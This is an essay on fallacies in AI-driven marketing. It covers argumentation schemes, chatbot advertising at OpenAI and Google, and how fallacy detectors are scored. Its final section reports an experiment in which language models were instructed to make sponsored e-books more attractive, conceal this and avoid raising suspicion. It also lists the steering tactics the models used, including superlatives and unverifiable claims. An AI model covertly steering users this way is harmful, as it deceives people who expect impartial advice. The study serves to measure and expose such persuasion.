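# Fallacious Arguments in AI-Driven Marketing and Whether Argumentation Tools Can Expose Them

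## Fallacies, persuasive software and argumentation tools

AI-driven marketing is the use of artificial intelligence to write advertisements, choose which products a shopper sees and sell in conversation. Much of it gives people reasons to buy, and some of those reasons are weaker than they look, such as a celebrity's recommendation or the claim that everyone else has already bought the product. Philosophers call such reasoning fallacious. Computer scientists have built programs that look for it in text, and a shopper, a consumer group or a regulator might hope to use them on sales messages. How much that would achieve depends on how much commercial persuasion relies on bad arguments, since sellers also lie, leave things out and give favorable facts more prominence.

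### Arguments and fallacies

An argument is a claim, called the conclusion, together with the reasons someone gives for it, called the premises. In "this kettle comes with a five-year guarantee, so it will last", the guarantee is the premise and "it will last" is the conclusion. Advertisements often leave the conclusion unstated, so readers have to supply it before they can judge the argument.

A fallacy is an argument that seems to support its conclusion well but doesn't. In a formal fallacy, the fault lies in the logical form. An example is "If a mattress is well made, it carries a ten-year guarantee; this mattress carries a ten-year guarantee; so it is well made." This fails because badly made mattresses may carry the same guarantee, and any argument of this form is invalid, whatever its subject. In an informal fallacy, the fault lies in the argument's content or how it is used. Advertising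 fallacies are mostly informal, which makes them hard for a program to detect, because the structure of the sentences doesn't reveal them.

*On the Cognitive Parsimony of Paralogical Arguments*, Lieto's review of three studies of persuasive software, starts from an old definition of fallacies as arguments that are formally invalid but plausible, and therefore persuasive. On its own, this definition is too broad because it includes reasonable appeals to expert opinion. Suppose one person argues that human activity is warming the climate because a climatologist who has studied the question for thirty years says so, and another argues that the warming is natural because a talk-show host says so. Both arguments are formally invalid, since even climatologists can be wrong, but only the climatologist's opinion is a decent reason to believe something about the climate. If formal invalidity were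 enough to make an argument a fallacy, it would also be fallacious to believe nearly anything on a doctor's word.

The philosopher Douglas Walton offered a way to tell the two apart. He argued that everyday reasoning follows common patterns, which he called argumentation schemes. The scheme for expert opinion is roughly that if an expert in a field makes a claim within that field, the claim is plausibly true. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that pattern. Walton listed six for expert opinion: how credible the person is as an expert, whether they are an expert in this field, what exactly they asserted, whether they are trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether the assertion rests on evidence. The conclusion is accepted provisionally and rejected if someone asks a question that has no satisfactory answer within the argument. The host fails the second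 question, which the climatologist passes.

An appeal to authority supports a claim with what a person or body says, and it becomes fallacious when that source has no relevant competence. Lieto's example is a cookery book recommended by Mario Draghi, the economist and former Italian prime minister. An appeal to popularity supports a claim with what most people think or buy. This can be good reasoning, since you have a reason to install a messaging app if all your colleagues use it. It becomes fallacious when the number of buyers is weak evidence for the conclusion, as when someone argues that a painkiller is the right one for your headache because it sells best.

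So a fallacy and a sound argument can have the same pattern. A program trained only to detect "so-and-so says it, therefore it is true" will flag the argument that cites the climatologist as well as the one that cites the host. To tell them apart, it must have or look up information about who these people are.

### How software came to sell

In the 1990s the American researcher B. J. Fogg coined the word "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", for a new field that would both design and analyse such systems. The field is now usually called persuasive technology. Fogg drew mainly on social psychology, for instance on the finding that people who are unsure how to behave look at what others do. Later, researchers whose work Lieto builds on linked the field to fallacies by drawing up a matrix that paired well-known fallacies with design features of websites and mobile apps.

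Some of the pairings are easy to accept. A "best seller" badge in an online shop is an appeal to popularity, since it suggests that a product is good to buy because most people buy it. A celebrity testimonial is an appeal to authority. Lieto also counts personalised recommendation as fallacious because it assumes that a person's tastes will persist, and likens it to the old rhetorical advice to use only premises that the audience already accepts. This seems unconvincing, because a recommender system, the software that picks products for a shopper from records of past behaviour, only predicts what the shopper will like. The prediction may be poor, but it is not an argument unless the system also gives a reason why the product suits the shopper.

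A question such as "which running shoe should I get?" asks for a recommendation with reasons, and chatbots give both. Advertisers noticed this early. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, published in November 2024, describes Microsoft as having long placed search ads in its chatbot Copilot (earlier Bing Chat). It also records that Google had announced ads for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, in October 2024. OpenAI had said it was not currently interested in ads for its own chatbot, ChatGPT, but Privacy International advised readers to be sceptical, since Google's search engine, Facebook and Instagram had all begun without ads. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026.

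### Advertising in chatbots at the end of 2026

ChatGPT's advertising grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports an annual revenue rate of $1 billion from ads at the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October, reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that the company was extending the system to 89 countries. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but not all of them see ads. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan but not on more expensive plans, and OpenAI does not show them to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

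The standard ad is a labelled unit below the answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a second format, which the company introduced in October. It shows pictures from an advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image for the user, and the pictures disappear when the image is done.

OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence" ChatGPT's answers, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes the answers as "independent and unbiased". By default, the model has no access to the ad beneath its reply, though a user can share the ad with it and ask questions.

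OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, but it acknowledges that conversations influence ads. Its system selects ads based on the context and intent of the current conversation and, with personalisation switched on, may also draw on past chats and memory. Someone who has just read three paragraphs on choosing an espresso machine may therefore see an ad for one underneath. The ad is labelled as paid, and OpenAI states that it is not an endorsement, but the answer above it has already helped to sell the product, even if no advertiser influenced the wording. Separating ads from answers also does not improve the reasoning inside the ads. For that, OpenAI has advertising policies and a button for reporting misleading ads.

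Google has gone further in letting the two mix. AI Mode, its conversational version of Google Search, has more than a billion monthly users and has carried ads since May 2025. In *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), Google announced tests of two new ad formats in AI Mode. A Conversational Discovery ad answers the user's question with text and images that Gemini, Google's language model, composes for that search. Google's example is a user who wants a home that smells like a spa. A Highlighted Answer is a paid entry in a list of AI Mode's recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. For ordinary search results, Google also announced shopping ads in which Gemini instantly explains why the product may suit the shopper, and ads containing a chat agent that answers questions using the advertiser's website.

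Every ad in Google's AI Mode is labeled "Sponsored". MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) describes a paid listing in the middle of the generated response, among the unpaid recommendations and distinguished by that label. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* quotes the reasoning of Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising business: "Now, you can ask Google anything, so the best ads must be answers." According to PPC Land, Google too maintains that advertising does not affect the substance of its AI answers. Because the recommendation list itself includes a paid entry, that assurance depends heavily on whether people notice the label and how they interpret it.

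In *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, Schwartz (2026) quotes Google as reporting that people already click on sponsored and unsponsored items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. This could mean that the ads are as useful as the other entries, or that users don't tell them apart. Schwartz wonders whether the rates would also be similar for text links, as they are for pictures of products.

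The same October announcement extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) notes that people there had previously used the service without ads. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were to follow by the end of the year. In the United States, Google also began placing ads under follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation on 6 November in which carousels of sponsored phones and phone cases appeared after two separate turns. US advertisers cannot opt out of these placements, and Google does not tell them at which turn their ads ran.

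Google's separate chatbot app, also named Gemini, looks likely to be next. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, describes a job advertisement from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that reveals a plan for ads based on users' conversations. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had no ads when OpenAI announced its own. The blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, written around then, guesses that Anthropic will carry them one day, though perhaps not in Claude.

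An ad in ChatGPT has its own title and copy, and it stays the same long enough for someone to check its reasoning. But when Gemini writes a new explanation for each search, there may be no other copy of the argument.

### Four ways a sales message can go wrong

Suppose a chatbot selling an air purifier tells a man with asthma that nine in ten customers chose this model, so it is the best one for his lungs. This argument is a fallacy because the premise, even if true, has almost no bearing on the conclusion.

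It might instead tell him that the purifier removes 99 per cent of pollen from a bedroom in an hour, when the real figure is 60 per cent. The reasoning is fine, because the premise would support the purchase rather well if it were true. But the premise is false, and exposing that takes a measurement or a trustworthy source rather than close study of the argument.

A chatbot can also mislead by omission, saying only true and relevant things but failing to mention that a product's filters cost £80 and last three months. A reader who doesn't already know about the filters has no reason to look for this information. Selective emphasis is a similar tactic, in which the seller says nothing false but makes the favourable points prominent and the unfavourable ones hard to notice.

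Finally, the ad may be just a sleeping child, soft music and the brand name. It appeals to emotion and makes no argument, so there is no inference to fault. An argument can also appeal to emotion. "Pollen could put your son in hospital, so buy this tonight" has a premise and a conclusion, and a viewer can ask how likely a hospital stay is and whether the purifier would prevent it.

Lieto treats emphasis as a separate fallacy, called "accent", and gives the example of an ad that shows a discount in big, bright letters above barely visible conditions. On this view, the layout leads people to infer that the large print matters and the small print doesn't. Lieto sensibly adds that bright colours alone are not a fallacy, and that the ad must also push people towards a conclusion its premises fail to justify. Software that reads only the ad's words can't detect this emphasis because it has no information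 about size or colour, so emphasis belongs with omission when judging what a text-reading tool can catch.

Real messages can be hard to classify. Google supports its new formats with the claim that 75% of people report faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. According to a footnote, the figure comes from a survey, commissioned by Google, of 13,189 online shoppers who already used AI Mode or AI Overviews for shopping. The figure may well be accurate, but the survey left out shoppers who had tried these tools and given them up, and feeling confident about a purchase is different from having chosen well. Whether the claim is a fallacy or an omission depends on how the reader interprets Google's unstated conclusion.

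### Argumentation tools and how to score them

Argumentation tools are programs that find, map, classify or criticise arguments. Argument mining software finds arguments by marking which sentences in a text are premises and which are conclusions, then linking them. An argument map shows the result as a diagram, usually with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections beneath it. People also draw these maps by hand, because a diagram makes a missing premise easier to see. A fallacy detector checks whether a text contains a fallacy and usually names its type. Other programs, which Lieto calls automatic counter-arguers, produce counterarguments.

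To say how good a detector is, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human judges on the same texts. Suppose the judges have gone through 100 sales messages, each of which makes an argument, and found 20 fallacious and 80 sound. The detector then produces this count:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious arguments | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound arguments | 8 | 72 | 80 |

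Precision is the share of flags that are right. The detector raised 24 flags and 16 were right, so its precision is 16/24, or 67%. Recall is the share of fallacies that the detector caught, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector needs to do well on both to get a high F1. When a detector also names the type of fallacy, researchers often compute F1 for each type and take the plain average, called macro-F1, so that rare types count as much as common ones.

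The false-positive rate is the share of sound arguments that the detector wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how common fallacies are. If the same detector checked 1,000 messages of which only 20 were fallacious, it would still catch 16, but it would also flag 98 of the 980 sound arguments. Precision would drop to 14%, or about six false alarms for every fallacy caught. Honest sellers would have good reason to complain, and shoppers would soon stop reading the warnings.

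F1 can hide this weakness completely, because its formula leaves out the sound arguments that a detector correctly does not flag. On a test set with 80 fallacies and 20 sound arguments, a detector that flags every message has 100% recall, 80% precision and an F1 of 0.89, well above the score of the detector in the table, but its false-positive rate is 100%. If a test set contains no sound arguments, the false-positive rate cannot be calculated.

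## How to read an advertisement as an argument and judge it

Scoring a detector requires first deciding which sales messages are fallacious. A careful reader finds the conclusion, supplies whatever the seller left unstated, identifies the argumentation scheme and asks its critical questions. The reader then judges how well the premises would support the conclusion if they were true; whether they are true is a separate check. The argument is sound if the premises support the conclusion well, weak if they give it some support but not enough, and fallacious if they look like good support but give almost none. Some messages contain no argument to judge.

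### Working through one reply

Suppose a man tells a shopping chatbot that his back aches after a day at his desk, and it replies:

> For an aching back, I'd go with the Alder chair. Physiotherapist Maria Lund recommends it, it's our best seller, and it's £120 off until midnight. Say hello to happier Mondays!

The conclusion is that he should buy the Alder chair. This reply nearly states it, and when an ad doesn't, "buy our product" is a safe guess. It helps to look for a second conclusion too. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition for fallacy detectors, distinguishes practical arguments, about what to do, from epistemic arguments, about what is true. Here the practical conclusion depends on an epistemic one, that the Alder is good for an aching back, and a premise can support one without the other.

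The overall scheme is practical reasoning: I have a goal, this action is a means to it, so I should take this action. The customer supplies the goal and the seller the means. In *The structure of argumentation in health product messages*, a study of magazine and television advertisements, Walton gives five critical questions for this scheme. Does the customer have other goals that conflict with this one? What other actions would achieve it? Which action is the most efficient? Can the customer carry out the proposed action? What other consequences would it have?

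Inside this larger argument are three smaller ones, each with a premise missing:

| Words in the reply | Unstated premise | Scheme | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Physiotherapist Maria Lund recommends it" | She knows which chairs suit an aching back | Expert opinion | The Alder is good for an aching back |
| "it's our best seller" | What most customers buy tends to suit an aching back | Popularity | The Alder is good for an aching back |
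| "£120 off until midnight" | If you wait, you will pay £120 more | Negative consequences | Buy it today |

A reader can easily be unfair to the seller when filling in the second column. Someone who writes "whatever sells best is best for every back" commits the straw man fallacy by replacing a poor argument with a ridiculous one that the seller never made. A fairer choice is the most modest premise that still connects the seller's words to the conclusion.

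A physiotherapist works in roughly the right field, so Lund's recommendation passes the question that Draghi's cookery recommendation failed. But the reply leaves out what she said, whether the manufacturer pays her, whether other physiotherapists agree and whether she has any evidence about this chair. Until someone finds out, the argument is weak. It would be sound if a good trial of the chair supported her recommendation, and fallacious if she were a tax lawyer.

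The best-seller claim is fallacious. People buy a chair before they have spent a week in it, most of them probably didn't choose it for a bad back, and a low price alone can make a chair a best-seller. The same claim would be decent support for a different conclusion, such as that spare parts will be easy to find.

The limited-time offer is harder to classify. It gives a customer who has already chosen the Alder a sound reason to buy today, provided the price really goes up at midnight, which only a record of past prices could show. It is not a reason to prefer the Alder to another chair, but the deadline makes customers more likely to treat it as one, because comparing chairs takes time.

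"Say hello to happier Mondays!" contains no reasons, and a lawyer would probably call it puffery. The only support left is one physiotherapist's unexplained recommendation, so the argument is weak. Asking the questions about practical reasoning also reveals what the chatbot left out, such as cheaper chairs and the cost of returning this one. A program could generate those questions too, but the text doesn't contain the answers.

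Real advertisements often need more reconstruction. From 1975 to 1978, an American yogurt campaign showed elderly Georgian farmers while an announcer said that people in Soviet Georgia ate a lot of yogurt and that many of them lived past 100. Walton adds the unstated steps that the yogurt causes the long lives, that you want to live longer, and that you should therefore eat yogurt. The first step follows the scheme for arguing from correlation to cause, and one of the scheme's critical questions is whether a third factor explains both the yogurt eating and the long lives. Walton judges the argument fallacious because other foods, the environment or the farmers' way of life might be such a factor.

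Walton judges the health ads that appeared in *Newsweek* between 2007 and 2009 much more favorably. They mostly use practical reasoning, and several answer a critical question in advance. An ad for the chest-congestion medicine Mucinex addresses the question of alternatives by claiming that it lasts longer than any other sold without a prescription. One for the diabetes drug ACTOS addresses the question of other consequences by claiming that it does not raise the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Walton concludes that such arguments are basically reasonable. But he picked this magazine and period because he had noticed so many ads of this kind, so his examples can't show how common fallacies are in advertising generally. Advertisers also choose which questions to answer, and a medicine that lasts longer than its competitors may not work better than they do.

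### Badges, celebrities and small print

An online shop can make similar arguments without writing a sentence. Lieto and Vernero (2013), in *Unveiling the link between logical fallacies and web persuasion*, paired six website features with fallacies, then looked for those features on the first 150 shopping sites that Google listed for "on-line shopping". Put into words, the arguments run roughly as follows:

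| Feature | Argument | Fallacy | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller lists or customer ratings | Most people buy or like this, so it is good to buy | Appeal to popularity | 50% |
| Endorsement by someone famous for something else | A star footballer recommends this razor, so it is a good razor | Appeal to authority | 15.3% |
| Personalised recommendations | You liked things like this before, so you will like this | Audience agreement | 32% |
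| Visible purchases, browsing or wish lists | Others can see what you buy, so buy what suits your image | Appeal to force | 4% |
| Simulations of what a choice leads to | This choice has a good result, so make it | Appeal to consequences | 9.3% |
| Stressing some purchase information and hiding the rest | The discount is large, so take the offer | Accent | 56% |

Each percentage is the share of sites that have the feature, and a site can have the feature without committing the fallacy. Customer ratings ought to come from people who have used the product, which makes them better evidence than sales figures, yet both count towards the same 50%. A loan interest calculator also gives borrowers a reason they badly need.

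Personalisation is easier to judge when the shop gives a reason, such as "recommended because you bought a desk chair". The useful critical question is then whether buying one chair makes a person likely to want another, which it usually doesn't.

The most common feature was uneven emphasis, which includes revealing shipping costs or taxes only at the end of the purchase. Lieto's caveat is that emphasis is fallacious only when it leads people to an unjustified conclusion. One way to check is to imagine all the text at the same size. Suppose a shop prints "£120 off" in huge letters and, in small grey type, "with a two-year care plan at £9 a month". A customer with no use for the plan would spend £216 to save £120. The small print defeats the argument in the large print, so the emphasis is fallacious. If the small print were "delivery within five days", the difference in size would be ordinary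 design.

### When an adviser becomes a seller

Walton thought that judging an argument requires knowing what kind of conversation it belongs to. His *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* distinguishes seven types of dialogue by how they begin and what the participants are trying to achieve. In an information-seeking dialogue, one person needs to know something the other can tell them. In a deliberation, people work out together what to do. In a persuasion dialogue, they disagree, and each tries to change the other's mind. The remaining types are negotiation, inquiry, discovery (choosing a hypothesis to test) and quarrelling.

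People's obligations to one another depend on the type of dialogue. People in a deliberation must be willing to share information and preferences, whereas a persuader presents only what helps their case. A billboard for a chair may therefore leave out its short guarantee, and most people know that billboards are meant to persuade, but a friend helping you choose a chair should tell you about it.

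The man with the aching back asked for help with a decision. If the Alder's manufacturer pays the chatbot's owner to promote the chair, the conversation has turned from deliberation into persuasion without his knowing. Walton calls such a change a dialectical shift. Some shifts are helpful, as when two people deciding how to hang a picture stop to negotiate who will fetch the hammer, then return to the picture. Others block the original goal, as when a pay negotiation turns into an exchange of insults. An account of Walton's method in *K paradigmam raziskovanja vzgoje in izobraževanja* (2018), an issue of a Slovenian journal, tests a shift by asking whether the new conversation still serves the goals of the original one and whether both sides agreed to the change.

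So the chatbot is not at fault merely for trying to persuade. When you ask an adviser the reason for a proposal, the answer is a small persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation that helps you decide. The chatbot fails the test if it argues for the Alder while keeping quiet about a cheaper chair that would suit the man better. A clear "Sponsored" label would at least let him choose whether to hear a sales pitch.

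This standard is hard to apply. Walton admits that deliberation and persuasion are difficult to tell apart, since people can try to persuade one another to act as well as to believe, and a single conversation often moves between deliberation and persuasion. With a chatbot, which one is taking place may depend on a contract between two companies that can't be detected from the text.

Lieto and Vernero object to the whole approach because they think that excusing traditional fallacies in some contexts risks relativism, and that accounts like Walton's cannot separate fallacies from errors and weak arguments. The charge of relativism seems overstated, because the purpose of the conversation sets the standard and a seller cannot change it at will. Their second objection is better. If we know that a chatbot ought to be giving advice, we can work out what it should disclose, but not how strong the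 evidence from a best-seller badge is.

### How much a badge is worth

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford answer that question with probability. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, show that three classic fallacies have the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, so the fault must lie in the content. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, accordingly treat fallacies as forms of argument that can be strong or weak. On this view, the strength of an argument is a matter of how far its premise should change your belief in its conclusion. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

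P(good | badge) = P(badge | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(badge | good) × P(good) + P(badge | not good) × P(not good)]

P(good | badge) is the probability that a product with a badge is good. If you start at 0.5 before seeing the badge, and the shop puts its badge on 60% of its good products and 30% of the others, the probability rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.15), or 0.67. If the shop puts the badge on 60% of both, the probability stays at 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.30), or 0.5, so the badge is no evidence that the product is good.

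The strength of a badge as evidence depends on how much more often good products have it than other products do. If 95% of good products and 90% of the rest had it, the badge would raise the probability that a product is good only from 0.5 to 0.51. That probability also depends on how common good products are. In a shop where one product in five is good, a badge found on 60% of good products and 30% of the rest raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.33. The badge is evidence of quality, but the product is still probably not good, so "it's a best seller, so it's good" is too strong a conclusion.

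The theorem also shows how answers to critical questions change the probability. If you ask how the shop awards its badges and learn that manufacturers buy them regardless of the product's quality, the probability falls from 0.67 back to its starting value of 0.5. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* classes such an answer as an undercutter, meaning that it makes the premise irrelevant. A rebuttal, such as news that the chair collapses under heavy users, lowers the probability below 0.5. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) builds Walton's questions about experts into a network of such probabilities.

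This account offers no natural point at which a weak argument becomes a fallacious one, so anyone building a yes-or-no detector has to pick a threshold. Shoppers also rarely know the percentages. The shop might, but it has little reason to publish them.

Probability shows what goes wrong when a seller poses as an adviser. Suppose half of all office chairs have a serious drawback, and a good adviser would mention it nine times out of ten. If this adviser describes a chair and mentions no drawback, the probability that it has one falls from 0.5 to 0.09. A seller who never mentions drawbacks would be silent either way, so the probability stays at 0.5. A reader who mistakes the seller for an adviser will therefore trust the chair far too much, even if every sentence in the advertisement is true.

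His mistake is a bad argument from ignorance, an argument that something is absent because no one has found or mentioned it. *Rational argument, rational inference*, by Hahn, Harris and Oaksford, describes an experiment in which 73 people rated such arguments, for example that a drug has no side effects because none appeared in trials. People found them less convincing than arguments from positive evidence and gave more weight to reliable sources, as the theory predicts. So shoppers may well discount a seller's silence, as long as they know they are dealing with a seller.

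Hahn, Harris and Oaksford regard rules about evidence and rules about conduct as complementary, and advertising supports their view. An openly labelled ad with a meaningless badge breaks no rule about conduct but offers no evidence. A chatbot may give the man who asked for advice excellent evidence for the sponsored chair and still wrong him by hiding its sponsor.

### Can a picture argue?

All this assumes that advertisements contain arguments, but many seem not to. A picture states no premises, and a determined reader can always invent some, so any fallacy may be in what the reader added rather than in the advertisement.

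One vodka ad shows a giant bottle pouring its contents over a sleepy village, which turns into a glittering city. The philosopher Leo Groarke reads it as an argument: vodka will make your sleepy life exciting, an exciting life is desirable, so you should buy vodka. According to *The structure of argumentation in health product messages*, Groarke and a colleague, Birdsell, accept that such readings are hard to justify because pictures are vague, but reply that written ads are vague too and that people rely on context to interpret both. This is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't show whether any particular picture contains an argument.

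Computer scientists have gathered evidence on a larger scale. *Automatic Understanding of Image and Video Advertisements* (2017) aimed to teach computers to decode the messages of ads. *ADVISE* (2017), which builds on that work, describes a collection of 64,832 image ads with notes on what each one urges viewers to do and why they should do it. People were able to supply reasons, which suggests that the pictures gave them something to go on. But they were asked "Why should I [action]?", which presupposes a reason, so they would probably find one even in an ad that showed only a sleeping child and a brand name. *Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning* (2024), a benchmark that represents the arguments in images as trees, more cautiously accepts that some metaphorical images present no clear argument.

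A practical test is whether disproving the supposed premise would weaken the ad. Proof that yogurt has no effect on lifespan would ruin the Georgian campaign. It is hard to imagine a discovery about vodka drinkers' social lives that would ruin the village picture, so Groarke's reading seems optional. Chatbots mostly sell in sentences, so the objection has less force against them.

### Where trained readers disagree

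Readers who agree that an ad contains an argument may still disagree about what is wrong with it. Groarke thinks the vodka ad affirms the consequent, the formal fallacy in the earlier example of the mattress and its guarantee. Walton replies that the ad uses practical reasoning, which is a reasonable pattern, and that its weakness is leaving critical questions unanswered about the harm drinking does and how briefly the excitement lasts. Neither thinks the ad gives a good reason to buy vodka, but a detector that labelled it "affirming the consequent" would be right only on Groarke's reading.

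Their disagreement is mostly about labels. *The structure of argumentation in health product messages* also describes a dispute over omission, which has more bearing on what a tool could expose. Sara Rubinelli, who studies prescription drug advertising, found a "fallacy of omission" in an ad for the allergy drug Allegra that left out the side effects. She and her colleagues also criticised ads that put side effects in small print and technical language. Walton answers that whether an omission is fallacious depends on whether the ad is supposed to inform people or only to persuade them. A chatbot that doesn't mention a chair's drawbacks commits a fallacy by Rubinelli's standard, but by Walton's we would first have to settle whether the chatbot was acting as an adviser. Under either standard, a program would need to know about the chair to detect the omission.

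*Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely trained readers agree on what is wrong with an argument. Two specialists in argumentation read 400 arguments from a collection of fallacies, already knowing the type of each, and chose the template that best described the hidden flaw or decided that none fitted. In one argument, a student warns others against advanced courses because a single class hurt the student's grades, and the flaw is generalising from that class to all advanced courses. Overall agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.65 for false causes, 0.49 for fallacies of credibility and 0.36 for faulty generalisations.

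Robbani and colleagues call the overall figure high, but by a common convention in content analysis, anything below 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. These readers also didn't have to decide whether an argument was fallacious at all, which is the hardest decision in judging sales copy. In 60% of their disagreements about faulty generalisations, one reader had found a template that fitted and the other thought none did. A detector scored against only one reader could be marked wrong for answers that the other would have accepted.

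## What AI sales assistants say to steer a choice

The Alder chair and its chatbot are fictional, and real sales assistants may work quite differently. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had five language models recommend e-books to real readers. The researchers measured how often people chose the book a model was promoting, then examined what the models had written about each book.

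### Selling e-books to 2,012 readers

The participants lived in the United States and read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each picked one book, to receive free after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid participants the book's price instead, but nobody knew this while choosing. In the chat versions, participants told the model what they felt like reading, and it searched the catalogue and showed them five books. Software had randomly marked one of the five as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore, on average, no better than the others and no closer to the reader's request, so people who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

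Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments, in January and February 2026, and preregistered both, which means that they filed their predictions and analysis plans in advance. About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

- **Search.** An ordinary search page showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat, placement only.** The model put the sponsored book first but showed every book with its original catalogue description.
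- **Chat, persuasion.** The model wrote the descriptions itself. Its instructions were to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive" and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Chat, persuasion with label.** The model had the same task, but participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Chat, concealed persuasion.** The model also had to avoid raising suspicion, for example by keeping all its descriptions about the same length.

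Each chat participant talked to one of five models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book, before debriefing | Kept the book, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
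| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Putting a sponsored book first had little effect. Under search, the share of people who chose one was statistically indistinguishable from 20%, so when Salvi and colleagues report that persuasion "nearly triples" this rate, they are comparing it with advertising that hardly worked. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference either. When the models wrote sales copy, 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book than with placement alone. The share ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 people per model, these differences could be due to chance.

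With the label and warning, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, which was not significant. This is weak evidence against labels, because the confidence interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the label may have helped a fair number of people. People were also not randomly assigned to see a label, since the labelled and unlabelled groups came from different experiments, the second of which began two weeks after the first ended. Still, more than half of the people who had both a warning and a label took a sponsored book, about twice the rate under placement alone.

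### Noticing the promotion, and keeping the book

After choosing, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for participants who noticed no bias. Most failures came from not noticing any bias. In the persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With concealment, the share who noticed bias fell to 14.6%, which was not significantly higher than with search, but participants also chose sponsored books about a third less often.

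The 35.1% in the labelled condition is hard to interpret because the question was about bias, and someone who had seen a clearly labelled promotion might reasonably answer that they had noticed none. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nearly two thirds of people overlooked the labels. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people registered the label but didn't apply it to the advice they were reading.

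Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. The share who kept it did not differ significantly between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had convinced people, since those who had merely given in should have been happy to take the money. That's a fair point, but more than 60% of the persuaded participants did exchange their book, which would typically cost $7.40, for the dollar. Most of them can't have wanted the book much, and people are probably easy to steer between books they don't much want.

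Finally, the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Across those conditions, 73 people gave up a book they had kept, about 16% of the keepers, while 11 who had not kept their book now chose to keep it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. In the search condition, the change was small enough to be chance.

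In these results, people chose a free book worth less than $10 in a single session of about 11 minutes, after agreeing not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop would have more reason to check, and someone who used the same assistant for months might come to trust it more, or less. The figures are probably too low for some real campaigns, because the sponsored books were picked at random, while an advertiser would try to promote each book to people likely to enjoy it. Above all, the models promoted books because the researchers instructed them to, and even assured them that participants had consented to deception. So 61.2% estimates what a seller could achieve by giving such instructions, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot like ChatGPT if, as OpenAI promises, advertisers have no influence on its answers.

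### Eleven strategies for favouring a book

To find out how the models had steered choices, two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and identified eleven strategies, six for praising a book and five for criticizing one. Three newer language models then labelled every book description in the 1,207 conversations from the persuasion conditions. A strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. On 75 descriptions that two people had also labelled, the models' average F1 was 0.90.

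In the plain persuasion condition, the models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for non-sponsored ones. They tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, made unverifiable claims about critics or readers 43 points more often, and cited popularity as a reason to read them 33 points more often. Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

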